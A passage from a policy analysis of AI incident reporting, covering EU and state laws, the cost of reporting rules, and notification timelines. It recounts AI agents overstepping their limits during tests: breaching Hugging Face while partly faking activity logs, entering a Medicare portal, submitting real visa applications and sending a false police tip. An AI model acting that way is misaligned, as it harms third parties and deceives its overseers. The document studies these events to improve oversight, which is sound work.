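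Part of the disagreement is about harm. Fischer and Presta say that the breach arguably falls outside the Act because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Fischer and Presta link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) to support their doubts, but according to its summary, this breach was reportable and future ones may not be.

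The other question is at what stage of a model's development the duties apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori said the Act is product legislation, built around the concepts of placing a product on the market and putting it into service. A company can argue that it has done neither with a model it is still testing.

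The Commission has not accepted that argument in practice. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file another report the Act required, after its models left a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the Commission is right about that event, the Hugging Face breach seems unlikely to be exempt merely because it began in a test.

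The code of practice may be a firmer basis than the Act for requiring a report, because OpenAI signed it and it lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents it covers. For a developer that had refused to sign, the AI Office would have to rely on the Act's wording alone.

### The twenty visa applications

A 2026 incident involving an Anthropic model was much less alarming but is harder to classify. As Hoefer recounts, the model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

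The state laws would not require a report on these facts, because nobody was injured and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model tried to deceive Anthropic. The EU definition does not obviously apply either, even with the code's addition, because submitting a form that is open to anyone does not breach a system.

Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident, and he is probably right, though the classification could be disputed. Anthropic had told the model to submit a form, so the only uninstructed part was where the model sent it. The limit it crossed may have been unwritten, but the agencies' definition covers implicit limits. It is unclear whether twenty incomplete forms are "significant".

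| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | No, according to California officials; LawAI found it unclear | No |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach | Probably not |
| Federal guidance | Control incident | Probably a control incident |

The only definition that clearly covers both events is in voluntary guidance. The visa case also shows why a harmless event can be worth reporting. An agent might next submit a tax return or a court filing by mistake, and the officials who run tax and court websites could prepare if they knew that agents sometimes confuse a practice page with the real one.

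### What a wider rule costs

Regulators could answer all this by requiring reports of everything. The figures below are invented, and show only how the costs and benefits move.

Suppose ten serious events happen in a year, meaning events a well-informed regulator would want to hear about. A broad rule brings in 2,000 reports and catches all ten, while a narrow one brings in 40 and catches six. An analyst needs four hours to read a report properly.

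Under the broad rule, 10 of 2,000 reports are useful, or 0.5%, and reading them all takes 8,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is a year's work for five full-time analysts. Under the narrow rule, 6 of 40 are useful, or 15%, and reading them all takes 160 hours, about a month of one person's time. Analysts using the broad rule read for an extra 7,840 hours to find four more useful reports, or 1,960 hours for each.

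At $100 an hour, each extra serious event the broad rule catches costs $196,000 to find. That is very little if the event is an early warning of a disaster, but it may be too much for a less important one. A state agency may also find it harder to recruit five people who understand frontier models than to find the money to pay them. And analysts who read 199 trivial reports for every useful one may stop paying attention. If they recognised only six of the ten serious events, the broad rule would cost fifty times as much as the narrow one and catch no more of them.

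A second tier could provide most of the benefit with less analyst time. Companies would still file the 40 full reports, but they would describe the other 1,960 events on a short form that takes an analyst 15 minutes to read, which adds 490 hours. If the analysts then chose 60 of the short forms for a full four-hour review, that would add another 240 hours. We assume, for illustration, that they would find three of the four events that the narrow rule missed.

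| | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Narrow rule plus short forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 2,000 | 40 | 40 full and 1,960 short |
| Serious events caught | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Serious events missed | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Useful share of reports read in full | 0.5% | 15% | 9% |
| Analyst hours | 8,000 | 160 | 890 |

The result depends heavily on how well the analysts choose. If they picked their 60 forms at random, they would find one of the four missing events about once in eight years. The short form therefore has to include the few questions that separate a serious event from a trivial one, such as whether the agent reached a system outside the company and whether it tried to hide what it did.

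The calculation leaves out the hours companies spend writing reports, and it assumes that they report honestly. It also counts every missed event equally, although in practice a rule based on injury misses the events where nobody has been hurt yet.

### Should near misses be mandatory?

The Frontier Model Forum would leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. It expects a wide duty to produce so many reports that important ones are missed, as with the broad rule above. It also argues that companies interpret vague definitions differently, so nobody can compare their reports. It worries that wide mandatory triggers will discourage companies from sharing early warnings voluntarily.

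GovAI would make those reports mandatory, along with reports of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that otherwise a future incident could expose a serious safety failure that the developer would have no duty to report.

A voluntary system leaves the decision to report an incident with the people who have the most to lose from disclosure. Companies do sometimes come forward. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, and OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face without waiting for lawyers to agree that it had to. But Fischer and Presta note that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

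The objection about volume is serious. Arnold and Llerena answer that the law can require short, easy reports for many kinds of event and more demanding reports for narrower categories. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, and send many of them periodically. In their scheme, deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but other events could trigger one too. The test should be whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for example because it is unexpected or shows that a safeguard failed.

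That would be hard to apply as a legal test. An event that surprises one company may be routine at another, which is the inconsistency the Forum warns about. Arnold and Llerena propose that a regulator set out the details in rules. This would help if the regulator had staff who knew the technology well enough to write them.

A near-miss duty could also fall hardest on careful companies, because a company can report only what it notices, and one with poor monitoring would have a clean record. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments. A duty to disclose the results rewards companies for not looking very hard, and they recommend minimum requirements. A near-miss rule would presumably need a minimum standard of monitoring as well.

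Some of the disagreement is over what "near miss" means. Wei and Heim define incidents by their effects, so a near miss is an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The visa applications were arguably a near miss by that definition, but they were probably a full incident under the federal guidance, because the agent had already crossed its limits. Someone who agrees with the Forum that near-miss reporting should stay voluntary might still want a mandatory report of the visa applications if they use the federal definition. The largest gap in the current laws is for events of this sort, where an agent did something it should not have done but nobody was badly hurt. Lawmakers could close that gap without requiring a report of every failed attempt.

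Several proposals to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting would leave that gap open. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested such a system in March 2024. One version, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the visa applications would clearly have to be reported.

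GovAI's case for covering training, evaluation and internal use is stronger than its case for covering every near miss, and the Forum does not argue against covering these stages in its brief. Both events above happened during tests. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so a rule that applies only after release would miss the models most likely to surprise people.

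Tests are designed to make models fail, so requiring companies to report every test failure would give them a reason to run easier tests. A rule could instead require companies to report anything a model does to somebody else's system, but not what it does inside a test designed to provoke it. This rule would cover both events, but it would miss an agent that quietly disabled its own company's monitoring, which would need a separate category.

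### Who can change the definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Newsom's spokesperson defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the legislature would have to revisit the definition of "critical safety incident" on its own initiative. In New York, the office that receives the reports must say each year from 2028 whether any part of the act needs changing. The Illinois bill sets a similar duty from 2029.

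*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. It may be short, since Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold for reporting.

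## Getting a notice to the people who can act on it

A company can recognise a reportable incident, report it on time, and still reach nobody who can act on it. The recipient needs the authority to take the step that would reduce the harm, the skill to understand the notice, and enough time for the step to matter. People often have only some of these. A minister can order a website offline but probably can't read its server logs, while the contractor who maintains the site can read them but may need permission to switch anything off. A regulator who receives a thorough report six months later may have the authority and skill but is too late to help.

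One event can require notices to several recipients, and each may need a different message because irrelevant details would slow them down. When the agent in the earlier example changed forty appointments at a clinic, the receptionist could repair the schedule from a list of old and new times. Whoever runs the clinic's server would need to know which account the agent used, when it was active, and whether it touched anything else.

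The choice of recipient also depends on what the notice is for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. A notice meant to stop an attack should go to people who can stop it, while one meant to show whether a company behaves responsibly should go to a regulator. If a single report has to serve both purposes, it may arrive too late to stop the attack or contain too little detail for the regulator to judge the company's behavior.

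### Who should hear first

The table below applies this test to five kinds of information. It assumes a developer made the discovery, but an outside researcher or evaluator could also use most of it.

| Information | First recipient, and what it can do | Later recipients, and what they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw shared by several models | Safeguard engineers at each affected developer: test their own model and fix it | Government testing institutes: check the fix. Businesses that use the models: switch to the repaired version |
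| A dangerous capability | Government specialists in that field, such as a biosecurity office: judge how much the threat has grown and prepare defences | Other developers and evaluators: test other models for the same ability |
| A breach of a third party | The breached organisation's security team: close the hole, save the logs, repair the damage | The national cyber agency: look for other victims. People whose data leaked: protect themselves |
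| A threat actor, such as a group trying to steal a model | Security teams at other developers: block the accounts and watch for the same methods | Cyber agencies and police: investigate and warn other targets |
| A near miss | The team that ran the test: correct the set-up | Other developers and evaluators: check their own tests. Standards bodies: look for patterns |

Notices about shared flaws and dangerous capabilities go first to different people because different people can act on them. Engineers can often fix a jailbreak in their own model. If a model is found to be good at helping people build a biological weapon, its developer can restrict access, but only government officials can strengthen public defences before a similar model appears elsewhere.

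A breached organisation can usually see only its own part of an incident. If an agent has visited several organisations, each may notice one unusual visit and think little of it. The developer can see all the visits in its logs, and a national cyber agency can learn of them if somebody tells it. So when the victim is a government body, or when the agent may have gone elsewhere, the national agency should get the notice on the same day as the victim.

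Near misses are usually the least urgent of the five, except when they involve a particular outside organisation. OpenAI found that one of its models had interacted with the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but decided that this did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Documents that the Australian government later released describe an unsuccessful attempt to reach non-public medical data there. If that description is right, the institute's security staff had good reason to want to know, because they could have checked whether another attempt would also fail.

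### The Medicare portal breach

After failing at the institute, the same agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The site is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The breach is unusually useful for studying notification because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November 2026, at Senator Fatima Payman's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the early sequence from them. The entries for the Australian Signals Directorate and for Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI come from The Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The entries for the technical briefing and the prime minister's announcement come from an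 Associated Press story published by Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. It is still 18 June in the United States, which is the date the prime minister later gave. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. |
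| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours later, and begins to triage it. |
| 14 September | After a weekend, staff start checking whether the vulnerability is real. The chief information security officer gives other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Repair work is under way. |
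| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability. Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cyber security agency. |
| Nine days after the email | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time, and officials hold a technical briefing with the company. |
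| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach after a telephone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. |

The email itself was fairly good and contained enough for a security engineer to start work. It described the weakness the model had found and what the model had read on the server, and said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI also offered to brief the agency's security teams and provide supporting evidence.

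### What went wrong at each end

The national officials learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. For up to 54 days, the company did not know, or had not recorded, what its agent had done. It then knew for at least another 29 days without telling anyone in the Australian government.

The first of those delays was a failure of monitoring, which no rule about notices would have shortened. OpenAI chose the second, saying that it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. Early findings are often wrong, so it is understandable that a security team would want to wait, but the delay kept Services Australia from closing a hole that anyone else could also have found. The agency needed to know the hole's location long before it needed an explanation of the agent's behavior.

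OpenAI also relied on a single email. Albanese's complaint that it went to a generic address is only partly fair, because an inbox for security tip-offs is a sensible place to report a vulnerability, and the people who read it were the right people to fix the portal. But an AI agent had also breached a national government's systems, and the email presented this as a "security vulnerability". That wording may help to explain why the staff spent several days checking that the flaw existed before anyone told the national cyber authorities. OpenAI could have telephoned, or written to the national cyber agency at the same time. It also had senior contacts, as Altman had met Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, earlier in September.

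Services Australia's delays were shorter, but some are harder to excuse. The agency has a cyber security operations centre that runs 24 hours a day, yet its staff checked the inbox only once a day. A weekend then passed before the formal checks began. The early warning on 14 September went to technology executives inside the agency, and nobody outside it seems to have heard until the next day.

The last delay is the strangest, because OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email and Services Australia took 12 days to ask for details. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were unsure what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. They could presumably have learned much of this on 11 September by replying to the email.

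The harm turned out to be small. Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. But nobody could be sure in June that the harm would be small, and the weakness remained in a government system for about twelve weeks after the agent found it.

### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies up to date as it learned more. It also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff to review it urgently. If that is true, it matters more than the company's promises about emails, because it addresses the 54 days.

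A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also promised to use "all the right channels", so that several parts of a government would hear about an incident. OpenAI had already announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act without authorisation.

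These are the right lessons, but they don't specify how many days "sooner" means or which people "the right channels" include. The next section covers how a quick first notice should relate to a fuller one later. The lessons also matter beyond Australia. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that took actions their users did not intend. A company that sends so many notices needs a routine for choosing recipients, and it will sometimes write to organisations with no security team.

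Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites against AI agents. The advice is sound, since other people will use agents to attack websites deliberately, but it is also convenient for Kwon's company, whose own agent caused the problem.

### What a receiver needs

The Medicare case partly supports the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond. If a law had required OpenAI to write on 12 August, OpenAI would have sent the same email to the same inbox, and Services Australia would presumably have handled it the same way.

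But the officials would still have known roughly four weeks earlier. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after its internal record, and the delay on the government's side was nine days. The Forum's warning is correct, but this case supports having both a duty and a trained receiver, rather than delaying the duty until the receiver is ready. OpenAI, a member of the Forum, told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said much the same.

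A competent receiver needs a contact point that someone watches all the time. This might have required very little from Services Australia, since its operations centre was already staffed overnight and only needed to receive the emails. A telephone number would also help, because a sender can tell at once whether anyone has answered. The receiver also needs a way to check that a message is genuine. An email claiming that an AI company has broken into a government server looks a lot like a scam, so staff should be able to call the company back on a number they already hold.

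Next come triage rules, which tell the person on duty what to do with a message without having to consult a manager. A simple version for notices about AI agents might look like this:

- If the agent is still active or the hole is still open, call the on-duty engineer immediately.
- If someone could be hurt or has lost private data, tell a senior official within the hour.
- If the agent may have visited other organisations, tell the national cyber agency the same day.
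- Otherwise, leave the message for the next working day.

The first and third rules would both have applied to OpenAI's email, and the Australian Signals Directorate would have heard on 11 September instead of 15 September. If someone had been watching the inbox, it would have heard on 10 September.

The design of the form also matters. In November 2026 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, revised its cyber incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first, according to *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026). Linking reports is especially useful when incidents involve AI agents. If three agencies each report a minor oddity on the same night, an analyst who links the reports can see that the same agent caused all three, which none of the agencies knew.

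A receiver should also name a person responsible for each kind of notice, with a deputy for weekends and holidays, and give developers both names before anything goes wrong. Otherwise an email to a team can sit in the inbox while each member assumes a colleague has dealt with it.

Junior staff may hesitate to escalate a problem, meaning pass it up to people with more authority, because they don't want to trouble a director over something trivial. CISA has tried to reduce the guesswork. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, reports that new guidance tells the agency's staff what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. With similar guidance, staff could have known in advance whether to escalate a breach by an AI agent to the prime minister's office.

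These arrangements are worth little unless people have practised using them. In *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber readiness, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue that checklists and plans are not enough, and that agencies need realistic exercises to find their blind spots before a real attack exposes them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended regular exercises that include government, companies and non-profits, so that the people who respond to incidents know one another. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, includes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary failure. In one, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. In-Q-Tel says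 that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. It has an interest in saying so because it is promoting its guidebook, but the Australian documents give no reason to doubt the claim.

A tabletop exercise would probably not have revealed the problem with the inbox, because everyone would have assumed that the email had arrived and been read. A better test would be to send a realistic notice without warning at 2.42 on a Thursday morning and measure how long it takes to reach a person who can close the website. A developer and an agency could run this test together at almost no cost.

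Finally, a receiver needs the power to act. Services Australia had that power and used it to close its own portal and move the data to more secure systems. A government office that receives a warning about a dangerous model is in a weaker position if it can only write back and ask questions. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes making one agency responsible for coordinating emergency containment, with the authority to obtain the information it needs to investigate the cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, argues for emergency protocols for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. Both proposals were written before the incidents of 2026, and both deal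 with events far worse than the Medicare breach. An agency that takes nine days to pass on an email would be poorly prepared for such events.

### What US guidance asks of developers

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is mostly about the organisations that would send a notice. Its ten practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is for developers to run drills that cover reporting as well as detection and recovery. A company that ran these drills would find out before an incident if it had no contact at a foreign health agency.

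Another recommendation is that developers create channels for receiving reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. The victim sometimes knows about an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July, although most of the debate assumes that the developer knows first. A victim that suspects an AI company's agent needs somewhere to send its evidence, and a general customer-support address is unlikely to be good enough.

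It makes sense that the guidance lists coordinating with affected parties and notifying government as separate practices, because the two recipients need different things. Services Australia needed to repair a server, while the national cyber agency needed to find out whether the agent had reached any other systems. OpenAI's single email was reasonably useful for the repair but hardly helped the agency.

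The guidance is weaker on the recipients of notices. It makes no recommendations for the organisations whose systems an agent might disturb, which is reasonable in a document for AI developers, but someone has to tell those organisations how to respond. NIST said in its report on the May workshop that it planned to update its general guide to cybersecurity incident response. The update would be a natural place to explain what ordinary organisations should do with an email like OpenAI's.

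### Finding out whose agent it was

All of this depends on somebody knowing which company to call, and the affected party often doesn't. Kwon agreed with the committee that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

A website's logs typically record the time of a visit, the network address it came from, and a short description of the visitor's software. An agent can look like an ordinary browser, and its address may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. To attribute an incident properly, the victim has to establish that the visitor was an AI agent and not a person or a simple script, which model it ran on, and who was operating it. The operator may not be the model's developer, because a business can build an agent on another company's model. If the business downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the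 developer may have no record of the visit.

Sometimes the victim has no reason to suspect an AI. Hoefer recounts that in July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. People also send false tips, so a detective reading this one would have had little reason to suspect that software had written it, and no obvious way to find out. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, almost all of which was the time Anthropic took to notice. The police could have done little to shorten it.

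Developers also hold evidence, since their logs can record what an agent did and when. A victim could send the time and network address of a suspicious visit, and the developer could search for a match. But searching can be expensive: OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. Looking for one visit at a known time should cost far less than searching everything, but a clinic that finds a strange entry in its log still can't expect every AI company in the world to search for a match.

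A national cyber agency could make the request on the victim's behalf. It would send the same few details to every large developer and ask each to answer yes or no on whether it finds a match. The victim would not have to guess which developer to ask, and the agency could notice when several victims described the same visitor. The weakness is that a developer that would prefer not to find a match can search carelessly. The independent investigations of serious incidents that GovAI calls for would help if investigators could examine logs at more than one company.

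Developers could also label their agents. The federal guidance recommends sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, and the gateway could add a verifiable signature to each request that the agent could not remove. A website owner who found the signature in a log would know whom to contact. The label would only cover traffic that passes through the gateway, and the worst incidents are likely to involve agents that have bypassed it. Criminals also would not label their agents. Labels would still help with ordinary mistakes, such as the visa applications, where the model used a public form.

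### The White House's reporting process

The United States began building a federal route for these notices in October 2026. President Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force in late September, and its first action was a response to Anthropic's visa applications. It told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

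By mid-October, the White House had sternly demanded that developers report serious incidents, but it had not finished the reporting process or said where notices should go. On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting, adopted its charter and gave Emil Michael the job of building a reporting system. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on control incidents, a much narrower range of problems. The guidance set up channels for developers to share information voluntarily with the three agencies.

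A company that ignored the demand would not obviously be breaking any law. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September is non-binding, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Emil Michael of the Pentagon has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies have reason to take the threat seriously because the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The threat may persuade a company to report something, but a rule would work better because it could specify which events to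 report, what to include, and whom to call at night. By November, the task force was trying to encourage reporting instead by advising agencies to go easier on companies that report serious incidents, according to an unnamed official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

It is also unclear who would read the reports. One of the three channels leads to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which co-wrote the federal guidance. According to an Associated Press story on PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Closer contact with the White House could speed up escalation, which Australia lacked. But a company may write less frankly to a technical body if it expects political staff to read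 the message. Kolt and colleagues wanted any agency that receives such information to be impartial, among other qualities.

By early December the administration had made more progress on other parts of its plan than on Michael's reporting system, which had no publicly known launch date. On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also set themselves January deadlines for board reviews and control standards. An opinion piece published the same week, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and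 Yang, 2026), still described incident reporting as one of the subjects on which the task force would reportedly make recommendations. If the task force's 120 days run from the October meeting, they end on 12 February 2027.

The system as described would carry warnings from American companies to the American government. In the Medicare case, the people who could close the hole were in Canberra, so Michael's designers will also have to decide whether the American government forwards such warnings abroad or the company must send them itself.

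## Setting deadlines, contents and a common format

A notice can reach the right person and still be too late or too vague to help. Laws on AI incidents usually set a single time limit, but the delay has three parts: detection, from the event until somebody at the company notices it; notification, from then until the company tells somebody outside; and explanation, from that first notice until the company can say what happened and why. Better monitoring speeds up detection, and a legal deadline can speed up notification. Neither speeds up explanation much, because that depends on how hard the cause is to find.

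### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The dates below come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and the last is the day Anthropic published its account.

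| Clock | Started | Stopped | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 July | 28 September | 72 |
| Notice | 28 September | 7 October | 9 |
| Explanation | 7 October | 9 October | 2 |

Hoefer observes that the case involves at least three different time periods. When the police complained about a two-month delay, they combined two of these periods, although detection accounted for about 89% of the time before they heard.

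None of the state laws covers the tip, because it injured nobody, but their time limits can still be compared with the nine days Anthropic took to give notice. Anthropic would have missed a 72-hour deadline, which would have fallen on 1 October, by six days, but it would have met a 15-day deadline, which would have fallen on 13 October.

Nine days is still a long time when the police needed only a phone call telling them to discard a tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after the notice and described several other cases, so the company may have wanted to finish that wider review before giving notice. The wait did no harm here because the department's system had marked the tip as spam and no homicide detective had received it.

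The explanation came quickly, probably because the cause was simple. The model had been inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Another developer could check its own instructions for the same gap in an afternoon.

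If a legal deadline runs from detection, a company gets more time when it detects something late or is vague about when it did. Outsiders can seldom check the date. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent a letter about break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. It asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside evaluation firm, had noticed odd activity in the test environments before 23 July. It also asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's reply to an earlier request had not addressed the question.

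A deadline could shift by weeks depending on whether an automatic alert that nobody read, or a contractor's puzzled remark, counts as detection. A rule could count the time from when anyone working for the company, including contractors, has the relevant facts. It could also require the company to report both the date of the earliest alert and the date somebody understood it.

### What the legal texts require

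The table gives the limits in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the RAISE Act's reporting rule (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), the Illinois act as the General Assembly passed it, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

| Rule | Time limit | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 1 January 2026 |
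| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| All three states, emergencies | 24 hours | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | As above |
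| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Becoming aware that the company's model was involved | For companies that sign |

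The starting dates for California, Illinois and the EU come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). BCLP attributes the two-day and five-day limits to the EU Act, but for general-purpose models they are in the Code of Practice.

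California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a shorter limit of 72 hours, which Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls "aggressive". New York and Illinois later chose 72 hours. A large developer that fails to report as California requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's 72-hour deadline is ambiguous. It runs from when a company determines that an incident has occurred "or" from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. If the company may use the later date, it can delay the deadline by delaying its determination. The more sensible reading is that the earlier date counts. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

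The 24-hour rule has a worse flaw. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four categories of critical safety incident require harm to have happened already. The rule would therefore mostly protect people after someone else has been harmed. If a company found that its agent had put fifty people in danger but nobody had come to harm yet, these laws seem to impose no duty to warn anyone that day, unless the agent had also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes.

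### Premature reports and late ones

The Frontier Model Forum wants deadlines that allow for thorough analysis. It objects specifically to time limits that implicitly assume a company has already found the root cause or assessed the full impact. It expects that such limits would either produce unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on companies. It does not name a law that sets such a limit.

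Under the state laws, a company can file the standard report without knowing what caused the incident. The report has four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU code requires more in an initial report, including the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. But act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company lacking some of this information at first only has to record that it is missing.

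The Forum is right that analysing the cause of an incident takes time. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 36 days after it acknowledged that the agents were its own. If a law had required a complete report within 72 hours, its engineers might have relied on the activity logs that the agents had partly faked, and sent officials a confident but wrong account.

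Companies have reason to warn others quickly because delay can do harm while they investigate. A vulnerability stays open, as the one in the Medicare portal did, other victims don't know to look, and the affected organisation may delete logs that would have helped. A mistaken early warning might take the recipient a day to check. That risk is usually worth taking, but not always, since an agency might respond to a false alarm by shutting down a service that patients need.

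Both sides can get most of what they want, because the warning and the analysis can be separate documents. The warning should come within hours or a few days, and the analysis can follow later.

### A report in stages

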